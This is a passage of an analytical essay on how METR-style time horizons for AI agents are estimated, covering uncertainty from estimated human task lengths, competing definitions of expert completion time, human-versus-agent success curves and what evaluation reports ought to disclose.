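The method is also circular if the purpose is to measure AI agents. An evaluator who sets a task's length from agents' results, then uses that length to calculate agents' horizons, has assumed that human time and AI difficulty rise together. Using AI results to find mistakes is safer. If agents that fail most two-hour tasks keep solving one rated at 18 hours, the evaluator should check whether the rating is wrong or the task has a loophole.

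### Why Opus 4.6's horizon could be 5 hours or 66

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. To calculate an interval, METR repeatedly resamples its groups of related tasks, the tasks within them, and the agent's attempts, then refits the curve to each sample to see how much the horizon changes. The recorded task lengths stay the same throughout, so the interval accounts for the limited number of tasks but not for errors in their lengths.

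The interval is so wide because the suite has too few tasks that Opus 4.6 fails. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks with estimated times of more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. If a random sample leaves out several of the five it never solved, the fitted curve falls very slowly and reaches 50% at a much longer task length. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so the upper end of the interval is more than twice the length of any task METR had tested.

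With so little data on long tasks, results on very short tasks can change the estimated horizon. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this raised the model's success rate. The model's few failures on these easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower. Without them, the curve was steeper and fell to 50% at a shorter task length.

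A handful of long tasks affected the horizon even more. METR recalculated it without the tasks it has made public, in case models had seen them in training, and the figure for Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from removing RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. METR considers those results legitimate. If the RE-Bench problems are the five long tasks with human measurements, the lower figure relies on estimated human times for every task of eight hours or more.

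METR's correction for noise in the task lengths, described earlier, also lowers the horizon, to about 7 hours 38 minutes with its usual curve. The correction is very uncertain, because adding as much noise as METR thinks the task lengths already contain increased the horizon by anywhere from 0% to 150%.

Adding more tasks with estimated human times can make a horizon look more precise than it is. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval was 4.4 times its estimated horizon in the original suite and 2.3 times in the January suite, which had 17 more long tasks. Much of that improvement is probably real, since ErnestScribbler found that uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals only slightly. But if METR's researchers tend to overestimate how long the long tasks take, adding more of their estimates will narrow the interval around a horizon that is too high.

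### Timing a sample of the estimated tasks

The November 2026 suite depends even more on this kind of judgement. Faisal reports that most of its human times are estimates, and Newsroom America describes the tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added as "estimated to take humans far longer" than those in the original suite. If these estimates are as accurate as the ones METR tested, about one in five is wrong by more than a factor of four. They could easily be less accurate, since people get little practice at predicting how long such tasks take.

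An evaluator can check whether the estimates are too high or too low overall by timing a random sample of the long tasks. If the evaluator timed one attempt at each of 20 tasks, the average ratio of measured to estimated time would have a 95% margin of a factor of about 1.8, given METR's figures for the errors in estimates and attempts. The evaluator could then adjust the estimates for the untimed tasks by that ratio. With only five timed tasks, the margin would be a factor of about 3, too wide to detect a twofold bias.

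Timing 20 tasks at 40 hours per attempt would take 800 hours and cost $120,000, before allowing for failed attempts. Choosing the tasks at random matters because baseliners who pick their own will tend to pick ones they expect to finish. The evaluator also has to count unfinished attempts as censored times, or the correction will make the remaining tasks look too short.

The original estimates remain useful after experts attempt the tasks. METR replaces an estimate once it has a successful baseline, but a single attempt is noisy, so a weighted average of the two should be more accurate. With METR's error figures, the attempt gets 64% of the weight and the estimate 36%, on a log scale. If a researcher estimated 40 hours and one expert finished in 16, the combined figure is about 22 hours, with an 80% chance of being within a factor of 2.2 of the true value.

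## What "expert completion time" means in a comparison with AI agents

In the running example, six qualified experts attempted one task. Four finished, in 10, 16, 30 and 70 hours, and two stopped after 40 hours without a solution. If an agent completes the same task, its developer could defensibly call it a 10-hour, 24-hour, 30-hour or 51.5-hour task.

| Meaning | Length | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
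| Best expert's time | 10 hours | Fastest of the six |
| Typical time among those who succeed | 24 hours | Geometric mean of the four finishing times |
| Time by which half of all qualified experts finish | 30 hours | Kaplan–Meier median, which includes the two unfinished attempts |
| Hours bought until someone succeeds | 51.5 hours | All 206 hours worked, divided by four successes |
| Insider's time | 8 hours (invented) | Time the code's own maintainer would need |

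METR's method gives 24 hours. None of the six experts knew the codebase, so the table's figure for the insider is invented.

The largest of the four measured figures is about five times the smallest. If agents' time horizons double every 3.6 months, a fivefold increase takes about eight and a half months, so changing the definition of completion time could look like most of a year's progress. METR says in its January note that different conventions for human times could change the time horizon by a factor of more than 1.25, but the effect on a single long task can be much larger.

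### Which meaning suits which question

An employer comparing costs needs to know how many hours it would have to buy. At $150 an hour, 51.5 hours of outside expert time cost $7,725. Suppose an agent costs $250 per run and succeeds at this task half the time, and an engineer paid the same hourly rate takes three hours to check each result. The employer needs two runs on average, so one success costs $500 for the runs and $900 for the checking, or $1,400. That is far less than hiring outside experts, but slightly more than the $1,200 for the maintainer's eight hours.

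Checking is easy to overlook because it takes little time on small jobs. In METR's experiment on its own software, Kwa and colleagues found that maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to grade a solution and contractors took 8. They also calculated that more than 80% of agents' successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would. That comparison excludes failed runs, which the employer also pays for.

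The employer also can't assume that an agent will succeed on a second run after failing the first. Nguyen and Fithian looked at sets of repeated runs by one AI on one task. In METR's data, 83% of the sets were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs had been independent. An agent that succeeds on half of all tasks of a certain length may therefore fail some of them no matter how many times the employer reruns it. Hiring a second human expert, who brings different knowledge, may help more than running the same agent again.

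When assessing risk, the right definition of expert completion time depends on the danger. If the worry is that an agent could help people do something harmful that they couldn't do alone, the comparison should be with those people, and their failures matter a great deal. Suppose only two in twenty could ever complete a dangerous task, and those two would need 24 hours. Calling it a 24-hour task would hide that the other eighteen couldn't do it at all. If the worry is that AI will automate AI research, the better comparison is with the engineers who do that research now. They are highly skilled insiders, so their times may be much shorter than a contractor's.

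A safety policy that sets a threshold in expert hours also has to define how those hours are counted. Suppose a developer has promised to pause training once its agents can do 40-hour tasks. Success on the example task would trigger the pause only if the developer counts the hours bought per success, because the task takes less than 40 hours under the other four definitions. If the developer could choose the definition after seeing the results, it could avoid the pause without changing the agent.

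The typical expert's time is too weak a standard for a claim of superhuman ability. The best expert's time is closer to the right standard, although a high percentile of expert speed is more stable because the fastest time depends on how many people try. Anyone claiming this also has to specify in what respect the agent is superhuman. An agent that finishes the example task in two hours is faster than all six experts, but if it succeeds in only half its runs, it is less reliable than the group, in which four of six succeeded.

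Witkin argues that agents should be compared with people who have the relevant expertise. If a typical baseliner needs five hours for a task and a suitable engineer needs one, saying that the agent can do five hours of human work overstates how much engineering labour it can replace. This is a good argument when a company is replacing its own staff, but a weaker one when the company has no such engineer and would otherwise hire a contractor.

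### Failures count against agents but not against people

METR's 24-hour figure leaves out failed human attempts but counts failed agent attempts, which lower the agent's success rate and therefore its horizon.

An agent has a 24-hour horizon if it succeeds at half of the tasks rated at 24 hours. But only two of the six experts finished the example task within 24 hours, so an expert given exactly that long has about a one in three chance of finishing it. The agent therefore has to succeed more often than an expert given 24 hours to get a 24-hour horizon.

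Rating the task at 30 hours would remove the mismatch, because half the experts finish by then. An expert given 30 hours and an agent with a 30-hour horizon would then both be expected to succeed half the time.

METR estimates that its own human baseliners, scored the same way as agents, have a time horizon of only about 1 to 1.5 hours. By that measure, o3 was already ahead of them when Kwa and colleagues reported its horizon of 110 minutes.

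METR doesn't accept that conclusion, because it designed the payment scheme to collect successful attempts rather than to measure how often people succeed. Another reason for doubt, which Witkin quotes from METR's HCAST paper, is that people at work mostly attempt tasks they and their employers are confident they can do. METR assigned tasks to baseliners, sometimes outside their specialities, so they had less chance to avoid unsuitable work. The baseliners' horizon is therefore poor evidence of how reliable professionals are in their own jobs.

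Leaving out failed human attempts is harmless if the times are used only to rank tasks from short to long. It becomes a problem when someone takes a 24-hour horizon to mean that the agent performs like an expert given 24 hours. METR's definition doesn't support that interpretation, although the name "time horizon" can suggest it.

### Comparing agents with human success rates

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes dropping the fixed 50% standard. It fits one curve to people's successes and failures and another to the agent's, then finds the longest task on which the agent is at least as reliable as people.

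The essay starts from the fact that people, like agents, succeed less often on longer tasks. The curve fitted to METR's baseliners puts their chance of success at 22% on a 16-hour task and about 3% on a month-long task. If people can't reach 50% on such tasks, an agent could match them at every length and still have a short 50% horizon. The essay anticipates the objection that a competent person can finish almost any long job. That may be true of work that is long because it has many routine steps. But METR's longer tasks may also be harder in other ways, and a month-long task on the same trend could be more like proving a difficult theorem.

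The 3% figure seems to be based on every hour of a calendar month. For a working month of 167 hours, people have about a 7% chance on the same curve.

Both curves have the form

p(success) = σ(a − b × log₂ d)

where d is the task length in minutes, a sets how often someone succeeds on very short tasks, and b sets how quickly their success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR's baseliners have a = 2.55 and b = 0.39, and GPT-5 has a = 4.1 and b = 0.58. GPT-5 therefore starts higher but falls faster. It succeeds on about 66% of one-hour tasks, compared with 56% for people, but on only 16% of 16-hour tasks, compared with 22%. The curves cross where

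log₂ d = (a_agent − a_human) / (b_agent − b_human)

Using unrounded values, the essay puts the crossing at 269 minutes, or about four and a half hours. This new measure is roughly double GPT-5's 50% horizon on the same data, which was 137 minutes.

The new measure also rises much faster, doubling every 1.9 months instead of 6.8. If an agent was already better than people on short tasks and its success rate fell no faster than theirs as tasks got longer, the curves would never cross and its horizon would be infinite. The essay therefore fits a trend that reaches infinity on a particular date, estimated as September 2, 2026. According to the essay, the evidence for this shape depends heavily on which few models the analysis includes.

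An addendum on Claude Opus 4.5 shows how unstable the measure can be. By this method, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 440 minutes, while Opus 4.5 had one of 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. Opus 4.5's b was 0.40 and people's was 0.38, so the denominator was only 0.02. If the gap had been 0.04, the horizon would have been about 15 months. According to the essay, the figure shouldn't be taken literally, because at the crossing point both the agent and people would succeed only a few times in a million attempts.

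The AI horizon estimates change greatly if better-motivated experts would do better on long tasks. In the essay's stronger human baseline, people's success rate falls more slowly with task length, so they succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%. Opus 4.5's horizon then falls from 444 billion minutes to 35.9, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's falls from 440 to 39.4. The stronger baseline also raises people's success on one-hour tasks from 56% to about 74%. The predicted date on which AI passes people at every task length moves much less, to December 28, 2026, or to April 16, 2027 if people succeed on 80% of 16-hour tasks.

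METR's objection about incentives is serious because the proposed horizon depends on how quickly people's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and early quitting would make it fall too quickly. The eight-hour limit on paid work causes a similar problem, since a low success rate on 16-hour tasks would be partly due to people running out of time.

Comparing success rates is still sound if evaluators give experts enough time and good reasons to continue. Evaluators also don't have to extend two curves until they cross. With four experts on each of 20 tasks, an evaluator would have 80 human attempts, enough to estimate the overall human success rate to within about 11 percentage points. The evaluator could then report that experts with up to 80 hours succeeded in, say, 65% of attempts, and that the agent succeeded in 58% of its runs on the same tasks. This comparison wouldn't cover tasks that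 take months, so evaluators wouldn't have to guess how experts or agents would perform on them.

A fixed standard remains useful when someone needs a certain level of reliability regardless of what people achieve. METR points out that some work isn't worth automating unless the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. An agent that succeeds 22% of the time would be no use for such work, even if experts do no better.

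### Why people's success might fall more slowly

If the human curve is flatter, one explanation is that people recover from mistakes better than agents do. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes several attempts to study this by treating task length like survival time. In the simplest version, an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute the task would take a human, so its success rate halves every time the task grows by a fixed length. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

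Later analyses used a more flexible curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, s sets the scale, and κ sets how the risk of failure changes during the task. The risk per minute is constant when κ is 1 and appears to fall as the task goes on when κ is less than 1. One analysis found a κ of about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. A 50% success rate on one-hour tasks would drop to about 31% on four-hour tasks with a κ of 0.37, and to 14% with a κ of 0.75.

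*Within-task hazards of AI agents* objects that these data can't show how risk changes during a task, because they combine many different tasks. Suppose an agent's risk of failure per hour is always 10% on half of all tasks and 50% on the other half. Its average risk is 30% in the first hour. Most early failures are on the riskier tasks, so the average risk among the remaining attempts drops to 24% in the second hour and 19% in the third, even though the risk on each task hasn't changed.

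Differences between people could have the same effect. If only some baseliners suit a task, the others will tend to fail early, and those who remain will look increasingly reliable. The low κ for people is therefore weak evidence that human persistence explains the gap. Evaluators could test this explanation more directly by recording when mistakes happen within an attempt and whether the person or agent corrects them.

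### Does human time measure difficulty for AI?

All of these comparisons depend on tasks being harder for agents when they take people longer. That is broadly true of METR's tasks. In METR's 2025 follow-up, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, each doubling of human time multiplies an agent's odds of failure by about 1.8 on average. The paper treats the link as too weak for a meaningful time horizon if each doubling multiplies those odds by less than 1.28 for more than half the models tested.

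The link between expert completion time and AI success varies between kinds of work. METR's January note reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight than for software tasks, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. It also describes an OpenAI test on freelance software jobs, in which a model's success didn't correlate with the price of the job, a rough guide to the engineer's hours. METR couldn't explain that result.

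Even within METR's suite, a task's difficulty for agents depends on more than how long it takes a person. Kwa and colleagues scored tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether a mistake is irreversible or the task depends on a limited resource. Each extra point lowered agents' success rates by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length predicted. A task may also be easier for a model than its length suggests if the model has already seen the solution. Witkin notes that about 34% of HCAST tasks have public solutions.

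Nguyen and Fithian examined the link in detail with the flexible curve described earlier, which replaces METR's straight-line link between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. In their fuller model, the difficulty of a task is

difficulty = f(log human time) + family effect + task effect

The function f is the flexible curve, which is the same for every AI. The family effect lets groups of similar tasks be harder or easier than expected for their length, and the task effect does the same for individual tasks. The model estimates all of these together with each AI's ability.

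To test the curve, they divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four groups, and predicted results on the fifth, repeating this until they had predicted every group. Both models predicted better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which fall in the curve's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

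METR's chart can still be useful as a record of progress, because it may rank AIs well even where its labels in hours are misleading. When Nguyen and Fithian put their estimates of AI ability on METR's scale, the estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's horizons matched these estimates more closely than they matched the horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own model.

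They think it would be difficult to extend the suite beyond its current limit of 30 hours. They also see no reason to assume that difficulty would keep rising at the same rate for longer tasks, and their paper sketches a possible future curve whose slope changes again beyond a day. If 40-hour and 200-hour tasks were about equally hard for AI, a small improvement could raise an agent's horizon from one work week to five. If difficulty instead rose sharply after 40 hours, agents could improve a great deal while their horizons barely moved. METR's straight-line formula wouldn't reveal either problem.

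A flat stretch of the curve among the longest tasks would also be hard to interpret. Random errors in human times weaken the measured link between time and difficulty, which makes the curve look flatter than it is. Most human times for the longest tasks are estimates, so evaluators might not be able to tell whether the tasks are equally hard or the estimates are poor.

Nguyen and Fithian list among their conditions for a valid measure that human time means the same thing for every task, and they assume this without testing it. The condition holds only loosely in METR's data, because the task lengths are a mixture of averages, time limits and estimates. A better curve can't correct for these differences unless it treats each kind of length separately.

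### A curve instead of a single number

An evaluator could avoid choosing one definition by publishing the share of experts who have finished by each hour. In the example, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of that share is 17% after 10 hours, 33% after 16, 50% after 30, and 100% after 70.

Such a curve also allows a fair comparison with an agent. If the agent succeeds in a third of its runs, it does about as well as an expert given 16 hours. If it succeeds in half, it matches an expert given 30 hours. The comparison counts failures by both experts and agents, and no one has to choose 50% as the standard in advance. A risk analyst interested in the fastest experts and a manager interested in the slowest can use the same data.

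The main difficulty is getting enough experts, which is also why Kwa and colleagues didn't measure how success rises with time. With only six, the estimates are so imprecise that an agent that succeeds half the time could match an expert given anywhere from 10 to 70 hours. An evaluator could combine data across tasks by assuming that experts differ by the same factor on every task. But the result would depend on that assumption, which would work badly for tasks that some qualified people can never finish.

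A curve doesn't show how long an insider would take, or how many hours unsuccessful experts work before they quit, which an employer needs to know. The time-horizon formula and charts that compare agents over several years also still need one length per task.

The single number has its own drawbacks. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported that people often misinterpreted METR's original plot because its measures are complex. A single number can also hide how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long because they describe a task of typical difficulty for its length.

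The case for replacing the single completion time altogether is therefore strongest when a developer makes a claim about one task, because a list of every expert's hours and result takes only a line or two and lets readers draw the curve themselves. For a trend across hundreds of tasks, one length per task is good enough if the evaluator uses the same definition throughout. The median time for all qualified experts would be better than the average of successful times, because it counts failures and gives the 50% horizon a clear meaning. If fewer than half the experts finish, the evaluator would have to report that the length is above the time limit, or give an estimate and label it as one.

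### What a report should disclose

Published human baselines often lack the details readers need to tell these meanings apart. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmark reports for AI models that interpret images. Forty-nine reported a human baseline, and 47 of those gave a numerical score, but only one stated a time limit for the people involved. A missing time limit may matter little for those tasks, which are usually short, but it could make the result of a week-long task impossible to interpret.

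*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemistry and biology evaluations, was drawn up with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It says evaluators should describe the people in the baseline and how they were recruited, give statistics on their performance, and explain any differences between the human test and the AI test. It also repeats a complaint by Wei and colleagues that some reports describe a model as "above human average" without saying how expert the humans were.

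Companies have been slow to provide this kind of detail. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared spring 2025 reports from three leading developers with the standard. All three gave some of the recommended information, but inconsistently, and some details appeared in none of them.

*STREAM* covers benchmarks in general, so a report on multi-day tasks needs to add the hours and outcome of each attempt. For the running example, it could disclose the following:

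| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| People | Six engineers with at least five years' experience in the field, chosen before the attempts began |
| Context | None had seen the codebase before |
| Conditions | Hourly pay plus a completion bonus, no AI tools, same hardware as the agent |
| Finished attempts | 10, 16, 30 and 70 active hours |
| Unfinished attempts | Two, both at a 40-hour limit agreed in advance |
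| Stated task length | 30 hours, the time by which half of the experts finish |
| Agent's result | Five successes in ten runs, with the cost and running time of each |

Anyone with this table can calculate the other figures, including the 24-hour average and the 51.5 hours per success. If the report gave only "30 hours", readers couldn't tell how many people had tried or whether any had failed. For a whole suite, the evaluator should mark whether each task's length comes from completed attempts, a time limit or an estimate. The evaluator should also show how the agent's horizon changes when tasks with estimated lengths are left out.

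When nobody has attempted a task, *STREAM* asks the evaluator to explain why a human baseline wasn't appropriate or feasible, and to provide and explain another point of comparison. Epoch AI's estimate that an engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild gotree could serve as that comparison. The likely cost of timing four engineers, about $144,000, reasonably explains the missing baseline. Epoch AI would still need to say who made the estimate and how.
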